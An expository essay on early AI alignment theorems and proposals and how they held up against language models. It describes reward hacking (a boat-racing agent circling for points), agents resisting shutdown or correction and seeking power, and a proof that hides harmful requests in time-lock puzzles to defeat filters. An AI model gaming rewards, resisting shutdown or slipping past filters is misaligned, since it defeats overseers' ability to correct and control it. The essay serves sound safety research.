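# How Impossibility Results and Constructive Proposals in AI Alignment from 2015 to 2020 Fared After Language Models

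## What is being compared, and who says that impossibility results last longer?

AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to do what their designers and users intend. Much of its early technical literature dates from 2015 to 2020 and is of two kinds. Constructive proposals are methods, training schemes or designs meant to make a system safer. Negative results are theorems or well-supported arguments that a stated goal can't be reached or a stated method fails. Most researchers doing either kind of work had in mind an agent that learns by trial and error, like the programs then learning to play Atari games. By 2022 the field had largely turned to large language models, which get most of their knowledge from human writing.

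Some researchers hold that knowledge of limits and general principles outlasts knowledge of techniques. The alignment work of 2015 to 2020 provides a way to check this, because one small community produced both kinds of work in those years and the technology then changed for both.

An impossibility theorem is a negative result with a mathematical proof. Every such proof relies on premises, and the proof doesn't apply to a system that breaks one of them. Engineers can therefore sometimes reach the practical goal through a workaround that drops a premise, even though the theorem remains true.

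### Policies, rewards and proxies

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by scoring what it does. Each time the agent takes an action, it arrives in a new situation and receives a number. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. The designer needs to know how to score the task but doesn't need to know how to do it.

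Scoring an agent's behaviour was already difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write that the reward functions of the time were simple and often hand-crafted, but still led to unwanted behaviour. The standard example is a boat-racing game, which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) retell in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. The agent discovered that it could score highly by circling in a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

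The game score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy without doing what it was meant to measure. Proxies are common outside games too. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of websites that rank videos and posts by engagement because clicks are easier to count than time well spent.

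### The three stages of RLHF

One alternative to writing the reward function is to learn it from people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, began with simulated robots and Atari games in a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, producing InstructGPT with a method that became standard.

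It starts from a pretrained model and adds three stages. The pretrained model is a neural network that has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Ouyang and colleagues call the pretraining objective misaligned because predicting a web page is different from helping a user.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the labelling, and this stage used some 13,000 prompts.
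2. **Reward modelling.** The model produces several answers to the same prompt and the contractors rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers that people prefer. In the usual formulation, if two answers score a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), so only the difference between scores matters. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.
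3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answers fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them, and the reward model scores the answers in place of a person. Training raises the score.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that in the third stage developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically the one produced by stage one. For a single answer, training maximises the score minus β × log(p / q), where p is the probability the current model assigns to the answer, q is the probability the reference model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the current model's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Developers use the penalty because the reward model is a proxy, fitted to a finite number of human judgements.

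The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and they make no claim about human values at large.

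### What changed between 2015 and 2022

A typical agent of 2015 began as a random network and learned all its behavior from reward. A language model of 2022 was trained on a large share of what people have written, including a great deal about what they want and object to, before it received any reward. Reinforcement learning therefore contributes less to its behavior. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, compares reinforcement learning to a sculptor because it reshapes attempts the model already makes and can't reinforce those it never makes.

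Several of the older papers describe an agent whose only evidence about human goals is a reward signal or a record of human actions. A pretrained model has other evidence, and whether a given theorem still applies to it depends on that theorem's premises.

The recipe has also kept changing since 2022. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats RLHF as a process in which developers keep updating the comparisons, the reward models and the safety policies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, describes direct preference optimisation, which trains on the comparisons without building a separate reward model. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers who train models for reasoning and agent work often skip preference tuning and use rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct. Such a reward is again a scoring rule that somebody wrote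 down, so results about hand-written rewards may apply better to the models of 2026 than they did to those of 2022.

### Eighteen works

The nine negative results differ a good deal in how much they prove. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) uses Turing's halting problem to prove a theorem. Everitt and colleagues prove one about faulty reward signals, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) prove one about incomplete proxies. Alexander Turner and colleagues prove theorems about power-seeking in a paper that first appeared in 2019 and reached a conference in 2021. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) takes its impossibility theorems from moral philosophers and adds proofs about how much uncertainty they imply.

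Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is a mixed case. Its first theorem has a one-line proof, but they describe the more striking results, which are about simplicity, as semi-formal because these depend on what counts as a reasonable programming language.

The remaining three are not impossibility theorems. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove six small theorems about particular utility functions (numerical statements of what an agent wants). But they also tried several designs for an agent that accepts shutdown, and their overall finding was that none met all their requirements. They leave open whether some other design would. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) works through small invented games in which a proposed solution fails. These counterexamples show that the solution doesn't work in general, but not that every repair must fail. Beth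 Barnes and Paul Christiano's 2020 account of obfuscated arguments is an argument that came out of experiments with human debaters.

Three constructive proposals date from 2016: assistance games, from Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues; quantilizers, from Jessica Taylor; and safe interruptibility, from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. The 2017 paper on human preferences came next, followed in 2018 by three schemes for supervising systems on tasks that people can't easily judge: iterated amplification, from Christiano and colleagues; debate, from Geoffrey Irving and colleagues; and recursive reward modelling, from Jan Leike and colleagues. Victoria Krakovna, Turner and others developed impact penalties between 2018 and 2020, and Chris Olah's team published its work on circuits in 2020.

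| Work | Kind | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | Negative: failed attempts, with small theorems | No known utility function makes an agent accept shutdown and also meets the other requirements |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | Negative: theorem | No procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running it will harm people |
| Everitt and colleagues | Negative: theorem | If the observed reward can differ from the true one in any way at all, no agent can be sure of doing well |
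| Armstrong and Mindermann | Negative: theorem and semi-formal argument | Behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants, and favouring simple explanations does not help |
| Carey | Negative: counterexamples | An agent that learns human values may ignore a shutdown order if its model of those values contains an error |
| Eckersley | Negative: theorems | No complete ranking of outcomes for a population respects all of certain strong moral intuitions |
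| Turner and colleagues | Negative: theorems | In many environments, most reward functions favour policies that keep options open, which includes staying switched on |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Negative: theorem | Under stated conditions, optimising a proxy that omits something people value ends up making them worse off |
| Barnes and Christiano | Negative: argument | A debater can build a wrong argument whose flaw neither side can efficiently find |
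| Assistance games | Constructive | The AI helps a person whose goal it does not know and must infer |
| Quantilizers | Constructive | The agent picks at random among its better options instead of taking the very best |
| Safe interruptibility | Constructive | A change to the learning rule keeps the agent from learning to avoid interruption |
| Learning from human preferences | Constructive | People compare pairs of behaviours, and a reward model learns from the comparisons |
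| Iterated amplification | Constructive | A person with AI helpers splits a hard task into easier ones, and the next model learns from the result |
| Debate | Constructive | Two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides |
| Recursive reward modelling | Constructive | AI assistants help people judge the work of the next, more capable system |
| Impact penalties | Constructive | The agent loses reward for side effects on its surroundings |
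| Circuits interpretability | Constructive | Researchers trace how neurons in an image network combine to compute something recognisable |

The two halves of the table share many authors. Armstrong, Christiano, Hadfield-Menell, Krakovna and Turner each worked on at least one negative result and at least one proposal. If one half has aged better, differences between the researchers probably don't explain it. The table has only eighteen works, all well known, which biases both halves toward work that has lasted.

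### The case for starting from limits

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, make the durability claim most directly. They think safety research should start from the limits of AI and work inwards to current technology, and they call this more robust than a reactive approach that "plays catch-up with current results". They reason partly that knowing what is impossible narrows the search for a solution even before anyone has found one. If a proof shows that no design can have properties A, B and C together, researchers know they have to decide which one to give up.

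Their survey lists about forty results from logic, economics, control theory and AI safety, and sorts them by the mechanism behind the impossibility. In some cases, no finite procedure can settle every question of a certain type. In others, different causes produce identical data, or a limited amount of experience fits too many hypotheses. Sometimes desirable properties conflict, or an answer exists but takes too much computation to find. None of these mechanisms depends on how anyone trains a neural network, which is probably the best reason to expect the results to still hold when the technology changes.

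Brcic and Yampolskiy qualify the claim about robustness. They found some theorems too specific to be very useful, and others that rely on unstated assumptions. They also conclude that the most damaging results rule out perfect guarantees of safety but leave probabilistic ones attainable, which gives engineers who never expected certainty a lot of room to work. The claim is still a belief about method, because the survey doesn't check whether earlier negative results outlived the proposals of their day.

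### Principles that survive a change of paradigm

A second source makes a different claim, though it is often read as support for the same view. *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*, a 2022 essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, starts with an example from physics. In 1918 Emmy Noether proved that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. For example, energy is conserved because the laws stay the same over time. Her proof covered only classical physics, so it did not carry over when quantum mechanics replaced it. The principle did carry over, and Wentworth thinks it is arguably simpler in its new form.

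Wentworth expects AI to go through such changes often. Within about ten years the field had moved from image classifiers to image generators and then to language models, and he put the next paradigm less than five years away. He thinks work that fits current systems too closely will be thrown out. He doesn't advise jumping straight to the next paradigm either, because the space of possible replacements is too wide to search without the guidance of old principles. His cautionary example, listed in the table above, is Olah's team, which did impressive work on image networks and then, as far as he could tell, restarted from nearly nothing when language models took over.

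Noether's theorem rules things out, as any conservation law does, but it is not an impossibility result. Wentworth describes research as a search for the constraints that govern the world, which would include a sufficiently general negative result but also much positive knowledge. From his years in startups, he recalls that most code was gone within a year, while what the companies had learned about their users kept its value, as did an occasional well-designed library. He thinks general knowledge lasts, and a narrow impossibility theorem is no more general than a narrow method.

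In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues wrote that their way of setting up the shutdown problem would quite likely look nothing like the eventual one. But they expected any framework to face the same underlying difficulty, that an agent has reason to resist correction when its goals differ from its programmers'.

Wentworth's advice on picking the principles in advance is weaker. He suggests trusting one's instincts and looking for simplicity and generality. Noether's principle is easy to recognise a century later, and an essay that starts from a principle known to have lasted can't show how many equally elegant ideas were forgotten.

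### The opposite bet

In November 2016 Christiano argued for working on the methods already in use. His target was "prosaic" AI, a system built by scaling up known techniques that matches human abilities without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10 percent and thought that was enough to make it the largest focus of alignment research. He also thought that if such a system arrived tomorrow, nobody would have a method for making it pursue human wishes instead of some easily calculated reward.

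He had an answer to the worry that current work will become obsolete. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on unknown details of future systems, and the most likely version of those details has probability p. Someone who works on that version now has probability p of working on the right thing, so knowing the details in advance would make the effort at most 1/p times as productive. If p is one quarter, waiting to learn the details would make the work at most four times as productive, and researchers would lose the years spent waiting. He also expected later systems to share many techniques with current ones, so some of the work would transfer anyway. Some kinds of work transfer more easily than Wentworth's example suggests. For instance, a test that looks only at a system's behaviour can be rerun on a successor with a completely different design.

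Christiano doubted confident claims of impossibility in particular. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where three of *Corrigibility*'s authors worked, thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. He replied that showing a problem has no solution requires ruling out every way anyone might solve it, and that no argument at the time came close. He still wanted the question pursued, because strong evidence that the problem was intractable would mean that nobody could catch up on safety after building prosaic AI, and that preventing a catastrophe would depend on developers coordinating beforehand.

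## What would count as ageing well, and what do citations show?

Staying true is a poor test of whether alignment research has aged well. The theorems in the sample pass automatically, since a correct proof never becomes false, while the proposals can't pass because a training method is neither true nor false. In May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post about the power-seeking theorems, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He may be too hard on himself, but checking the proofs again wouldn't settle whether they are relevant.

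Four questions apply to theorems and methods alike:

1. Do its assumptions describe language models?
2. Do researchers still cite it?
3. Does anyone use it to decide what to build or what to avoid?
4. Has anyone refuted it, worked round it or replaced it?

Methods also depend on assumptions, though their inventors seldom list them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that debate and iterated amplification assume a system acquires its abilities and its alignment in a single process. Current models get most of their abilities from pretraining, so these methods resemble a theorem whose premise no longer holds. Arb Research's annual *Shallow Review* of technical AI safety lists assumptions behind the dominant approach, which adjusts a pretrained model's outputs step by step, including that models learn roughly human concepts and that training for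 wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour.

It is easier to observe whether a method is used than whether a theorem is. A company that trains with RLHF usually says so, while a team that drops a plan after reading a theorem rarely publishes anything about it. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is unusually open about the reasons for its choices. Shah, Irpan and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want measures that developers can apply at short notice, and they concentrate on those that fit the existing training process. They grant that other approaches could give more general theoretical guarantees but aren't sure those approaches would be ready in time. They also require their measures to hold only against systems that the next several increases in scale might produce, not against arbitrarily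 capable ones. A theorem about every possible agent will be of little help to a team with these priorities, even if the proof is sound.

The question about refutation means something slightly different for each kind of work. A workaround makes a theorem somewhat less important in practice. If a newer method keeps the central idea of the one it replaces, that idea has survived even if the old training recipe hasn't. Critics can also accept a theorem and dispute what follows from it. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), for example, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge wrote that the argument by Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't rule out practical work on the safety of future systems.

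### Gold's theorem and the machines that learned language anyway

The study of language learning has a much longer record of this kind. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold asked when a learner can work out a language from examples. A language here is a set of strings, and the learner knows a class of candidate languages. An opponent picks one as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order and with repeats, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner succeeds if, after some finite number of strings, its guess is right and never changes again.

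Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. Suppose the infinite language consists of "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on. An opponent can show the learner "a" repeatedly until it guesses the language whose only string is "a". The learner must eventually guess this, because that language might be the target. The opponent then repeats "aa" until the learner guesses the language made up of "a" and "aa", then moves on to "aaa", and so on. Every string of the infinite language eventually appears, so the opponent has presented that language fairly, but the learner never stops changing its guess and therefore fails to learn it.

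The proof puts no limit on the learner's computing power, so faster machines don't change the result. It relies on three premises: the learner sees only positive examples (strings that belong to the language), it must identify the language exactly, and it must succeed in the worst case, on every language in the class and for every order of presentation. The first premise matters because, as Gold showed in the same paper, a learner that also sees non-members, labelled as such, can identify far larger classes.

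Many linguists took the theorem as support for the view that children are born with strong limits on which languages they will consider, because children hear plenty of sentences but are rarely told which sentences are ungrammatical. Language models later learned to write fluent English from text without a built-in grammar.

This doesn't contradict Gold. His premise that the learner sees only positive examples roughly holds for pretraining text, which is mostly positive examples, but his other two premises don't hold. A language model is trained to predict the next token well on average, not to identify the correct grammar, so it may remain slightly wrong forever. Nobody arranges the text to mislead it, either, so when ordinary people write a trillion words and never use some construction, its absence is good evidence that the construction is wrong. Gold's opponent could withhold a correct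 construction for as long as it liked. James Horning had already used this difference in 1969 to show that a learner can identify probabilistic grammars from positive examples if the sentences are drawn at random from the grammar.

In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan found a more surprising workaround. They kept the opponent, the positive examples and the demand for success in the worst case, and changed only the task. Their learner must eventually produce only new strings from the target language, rather than identify the language. They proved that this is possible for any finite or infinite list of candidate languages, provided that each language is infinite. Exact identification remains impossible for many such lists.

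Their learner works through the list in order, discarding every candidate that lacks a string the opponent has already revealed. It marks a remaining candidate if every surviving candidate earlier on the list contains it. The marked languages therefore form a chain, each contained in the one before. At each step, the learner looks a little further down the list and outputs a new string from the last marked language it has found. After some finite time, the revealed strings have ruled out every earlier candidate that doesn't contain the target, so the target joins the chain. Every later language in the chain lies inside the target, so any new string the learner picks is correct, without the learner ever determining which language is the target.

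With this method, the last language in the chain may be only a small part of the target, so the learner may produce correct sentences but only a narrow range of them. Gold's difficulty reappears as a trade-off between being correct and covering the whole language, and later researchers have proved impossibility results about that trade-off.

Gold's theorem does well on three of the four questions and badly on the one about assumptions. Computer scientists still cite it after more than half a century, it shaped a long argument about how children learn, and people have worked around it without refuting it. Its premises were useful to Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who could see from them exactly what they could change. But anyone who read it in 1967 as a forecast that no machine would learn a language from text alone would have been wrong. Negative results in alignment could likewise help or mislead,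 depending partly on how people read them.

### Who still appears in the reference lists

The most prominent survivor in the sample is a proposal, Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). In its March 2026 edition, the ranking site Paper Digest placed it fifteenth among the most influential papers from NeurIPS 2017, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Dung and Mai call its method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a default ingredient in many training pipelines for language models.

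One paper's high rank doesn't show how proposals in general have done. The reference list in Google DeepMind's plan, by Shah and colleagues, is more mixed. It includes the original papers on assistance games, debate and recursive reward modelling, and the 2020 introduction to circuits by Olah's team, but not Orseau and Armstrong's work on safe interruptibility or Krakovna's papers on impact penalties.

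They also leave out Everitt and colleagues' theorem about corrupted reward signals. This omission is striking because Everitt and Krakovna, who both worked on the theorem, are among the plan's authors. The list does include a 2018 literature review that Everitt co-wrote and a 2020 article by Krakovna and others that collects cases of specification gaming, another name for reward hacking. One missing theorem is weak evidence about theorems in general, especially when two proposals are missing as well. The preference for measures that fit today's training process may explain all three omissions.

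Dung and Mai chose seven techniques to represent the kinds of alignment work that are now most influential. Three come from the sample: RLHF, debate and iterated amplification. The other four, which include training on feedback from an AI that follows written principles, are more recent. Quantilizers, impact penalties and assistance games aren't among the seven. When Dung and Mai mention that perfect alignment may be provably impossible, they cite a 2025 argument by the philosopher Marcus Arvan, not one of the older theorems.

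The 2025 *Shallow Review* is closer to a census of active research. Arb Research compiled it by processing every alignment paper on the main preprint server, all posts on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for researchers) and a year of Twitter. It sorts some 800 links into lines of work, with names and a short account of how each is supposed to help. The compilers say they aren't specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry.

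Arb Research's list includes current work related to several proposals from the sample. The largest entry by far covers the step-by-step adjustment of pretrained models, the family that includes RLHF. Arb Research estimates that this work has more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense", mostly in the labs' post-training teams. Other entries cover reverse-engineering circuits, with Olah among the names; assistants that learn what people want under uncertainty, the problem assistance games set out to formalise; and systems that settle for a good enough result instead of the maximum, the idea behind quantilizers. An entry shows only that somebody is still working on a problem, and the number of people ranges from a handful to more than 500.

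A census like this suits proposals better than theorems, because a theorem may not need the people and further experiments that a research agenda does once it is proved. Negative claims appear in the *Shallow Review* as labels. Arb Research tags many entries with the "orthodox" alignment problems they address, such as the claim that values are fragile and hard to specify, or that a superintelligence can fool its human supervisors. Researchers can organise their work around such claims without citing a proof.

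### Newer impossibility results mostly start afresh

If negative results accumulate, new ones should build on earlier ones. Two recent papers on language models suggest that they often don't.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters, which are programs that screen what goes into or comes out of a language model. The filters they consider run much faster than the untrusted model they screen, since a filter that needed as much computation as the model would be of little use. They prove that, for any source of varied innocent prompts, there could be a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no such filter can tell the two sources apart.

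The proof hides instructions inside ordinary-looking text. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random numbers to choose between words. The attacker's program works the same way, but replaces the random numbers with an encoded time-lock puzzle. The model recovers the puzzle from the prompt, solves it and finds a harmful request. Time-lock puzzles are quick to make but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve, so the filter, which runs for less time than the model, can't finish. In 1996, Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed building such puzzles from a long chain of squarings, which has no known shortcut without secret information. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

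A companion theorem from Ball and colleagues covers filters on the model's answers. Even when the filter can run for longer than the model, it can't separate harmful outputs from safe ones in the cases they construct, where judging whether an answer is harmful is itself a hard problem.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in these proofs is contrived. They have shown that some models defeat every fast filter, but not that the models people use do. They argue that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses turn into real attacks, and cite the 2016 theft of more than 60 million dollars through a flaw in an Ethereum contract. That is a reason to take the construction seriously, but it gives no estimate of how often real filters will fail. The theorem also leaves an obvious workaround, because it doesn't cover safety methods that can inspect the model's internal workings.

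They took their tools from cryptography. Their introduction cites Leike and colleagues' 2018 paper on reward modelling but none of the nine negative results in the sample.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, start earlier, with alignment training itself. A model's support is the set of answers to which it gives a nonzero probability. Training preserves support if every answer that was possible before remains possible, however unlikely. The KL penalty in RLHF tends to preserve support. In the exact solution to the penalised objective, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old one multiplied by e^(score/β), which is never zero, so harmful answers become rare but remain possible. Dutt and colleagues argue that a filter with a limited number of queries to such a model can't reduce the rate of harmful output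 to zero.

They also tested a simple filter that sampled several answers to each adversarial prompt and kept the one that looked safest according to a list of keywords. With the smallest model they report in detail, which has 3 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers fell from 42 percent with one sample to 28 percent with 16 and 26 percent with 64. With the largest, which has 120 billion, it fell from 24 percent to 12 percent and 9 percent at the same sample counts.

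These plateaus are much higher than the theory requires. If the filter has to release one of its samples, it must fail when all of them are harmful. But if each sample is independently harmful with probability 0.42, the chance that all 64 are harmful is 0.42^64, less than one in a trillion trillion. A filter that recognised harm reliably would do far better than 26 percent, unless the model gave harmful answers to certain prompts nearly every time. Dutt and colleagues found that much of what got through was harmful material framed as education or analysis, which their keywords missed. A filter that may refuse to answer can also avoid the floor, but it is less useful. Dutt and colleagues claim only that reweighting and limited filtering can't guarantee perfect safety, not that alignment is impossible.

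The paper by Dutt and colleagues has a section on impossibility results in alignment, where the older theorems would naturally appear, but that section relies on a 2023 survey of problems with RLHF and a 2025 voting theorem by Tianyi Qiu. None of the paper's twelve references is older than 2022. This is partly because none of the nine older results is about filters. Dutt and colleagues did build on negative work about language models, including that of Ball and colleagues.

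### What citations leave out

A paper may cite earlier work without using it. Ball and colleagues cite Leike and colleagues' 2018 paper, alongside two others, when explaining what alignment means, but their theorems don't use its method, recursive reward modelling. That mention would add as much to a citation count as one from a team that had trained a model with the method.

The opposite error affects the most successful work. An idea can become so familiar that people stop naming its source, which the sociologist Robert Merton called obliteration by incorporation. Dutt and colleagues write about the limits of training on human preferences, but their twelve references include Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 paper on InstructGPT instead of Christiano and colleagues. People can also stop naming a negative result once its conclusion is familiar, as the labels in the *Shallow Review* suggest.

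Selection is harder to correct for, because we can't tell from a sample of famous works how many theorems and proposals have been forgotten. Suppose researchers had published 100 of each, and 30 of the theorems but only 10 of the proposals were still in use. Theorems would have lasted at three times the rate of proposals, but someone who compared nine surviving works of each kind would see no difference.

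A fairer comparison would take a list compiled before the outcome was known and follow every item on it. The 2018 literature review by Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter would be a reasonable choice, since it was written before language models dominated the field and includes work that few people now remember.

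## Is it still impossible to infer what people want from behaviour alone?

Of the nine negative results, Armstrong and Mindermann's seems the hardest to reconcile with language models. They proved that a machine can't work out what people want just by watching what they do. Less than six years later, GPT-4 could give sensible answers to most everyday questions about what people want.

Their subject was inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with a record of somebody's behaviour and looking for the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. Unlike a machine that only copies behaviour, mistakes included, a machine that knows the goal can pursue it better than the person did, and in places the person has never been.

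To infer people's goals from their behaviour, an IRL system needs an assumption about how well they pursue them. The simplest is that they do so perfectly. Most later systems assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks each option with probability proportional to e^(β × value), so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. When β is zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach perfection. Mistakes of this kind are random and average out over many observations, but many human mistakes don't. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

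### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a planner p and a reward function R, and the observer has to find the right pair. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that the pair accounts for everything the person does.

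"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes the easiest case for the observer, who already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. Further observation therefore adds nothing.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. Somebody with that planner would behave the same way whatever they wanted, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

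The problem also arises with less contrived planners. Any planner p has an opposite, −p, which does for a reward function R whatever p would do for −R. If (p, R) explains a person's behaviour, then so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. So a perfectly rational person behaves exactly like a perfectly anti-rational person with the opposite goals.

### A shopper and a sticker

Suppose a shop sells the same coffee in two jars, one for £4 and one for £5. Maya usually buys the £4 jar, but buys the £5 one when it has a "special offer" sticker. Most people would say that she wants to save money and the sticker fools her. The table compares that explanation with two others that fit her behaviour equally well, and shows which jar an assistant would buy for her if it believed each one.

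| Explanation | What Maya wants | How she chooses | Assistant buys, no sticker | Assistant buys, sticker on the £5 jar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One systematic mistake | Low prices | Well, except when a sticker misleads her | £4 jar | £4 jar |
| Perfectly rational | A sticker, and otherwise a low price | She picks the best option | £4 jar | £5 jar |
| Perfectly anti-rational | No sticker, and otherwise a high price | She picks the worst option | £5 jar | £4 jar |

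All three predict the same purchases forever, so watching Maya for longer won't tell us which is right. But the three assistants behave differently, and only the first does what most people would call helping.

Asking Maya what she wants doesn't settle the question, because her answer is one more action to explain. If she says she wants to save money, the rational explanation still fits if she likes to seem thrifty, and the anti-rational one still fits if she always says what serves her worst. Both assumptions sound absurd, but that judgement comes from what listeners already believe about people, not from the record of Maya's behaviour.

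An agent that guesses wrong about what someone wants can have high regret, which is the reward its policy loses compared with the best possible policy. When there is no sticker, buying the £4 jar is the best choice if Maya likes low prices and the worst if she likes high ones. Tossing a coin gives half the maximum regret on average in either case, and no strategy has a better worst case. In general, whatever an agent does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible. This is because a policy's regret under a reward function R and its regret under −R always add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for R, so one of them must be at least half the gap.

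Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from Everitt and colleagues' theorem about corrupted rewards. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted their paper, one reviewer thought that adapting the bound to the new setting hadn't taken much work, and considered the paper's other result, about simplicity, the new and important one.

### Why favouring simple explanations doesn't help

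Learning theory has many results like the first theorem, known as "no free lunch" theorems. They usually no longer prevent learning once the learner can favour simple explanations. After 1, 1, 1, 1, the next number could logically be 7, but the simplest rule predicts another 1.

Armstrong and Mindermann tried the same remedy. They measured the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, and then built three degenerate pairs, which fit the behaviour without explaining it:

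- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner that takes whatever pays most right now, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- the greedy planner and its reward function with both signs reversed.

These degenerate pairs are all nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour. A short program can apply the simplest pair's planner to its reward function to get the policy, then put the policy into any of the three forms. This adds only a few lines.

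Reversing the signs of the true pair also adds almost no complexity, so an observer can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. If the observer gives R and −R equal weight, every action has an expected reward of zero, and the observer has no reason to choose one action over another.

The length of the wrapping depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true pair is written as the single character 0 and every other pair is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations like these are short.

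They also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, so that a preference for simplicity would reject it outright. A sensible account of a person has to specify which habits count as biases and how strong each bias is (anchoring seems to affect what people pay for chocolate more than for wine). The policy doesn't contain that information, and people don't agree on it. In one study, American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

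This part of the argument has a gap, because the sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the simplest one that generates the same behaviour. Perhaps brains contain something like goals and something like planning, and the shortest program for a person's behaviour uses both. Critics have added that the same reasoning would count against physics, where a bare list of everything that happens also fits the data. In a follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong explains why he thinks physics is different. He imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist would get the same answers from either theory. Two theories of someone's preferences can also make the same predictions, but an AI may produce very different worlds depending on which set of preferences it maximises.

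The conjecture remains unproved, but the problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on it. A designer could fix that problem by telling the machine which sign is right. The designer could also exclude the three degenerate pairs by requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that mixtures would still meet this requirement, such as a pair that uses the first degenerate form in half of situations and the second in the rest. Measuring complexity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

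Yet people routinely infer what others want, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody can derive these assumptions from observed behaviour alone. Armstrong's essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* treats making them as a stance that people adopt by instinct to find out what somebody wants, rather than to predict what they will do.

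### Which assumptions are enough

Researchers already knew that IRL was ambiguous. Amin and Singh (2016) give two basic examples in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: a reward that is the same everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. The doubling is harmless because the person still ranks outcomes the same way. Watching the person in more environments can remove much of the remaining ambiguity, provided the person acts optimally. Somebody who walks to work through a park may like parks or short routes, and their choice on a day when the park route is longer will show which. But watching Maya in a new shop wouldn't help, because all three explanations would fit her purchases there too.

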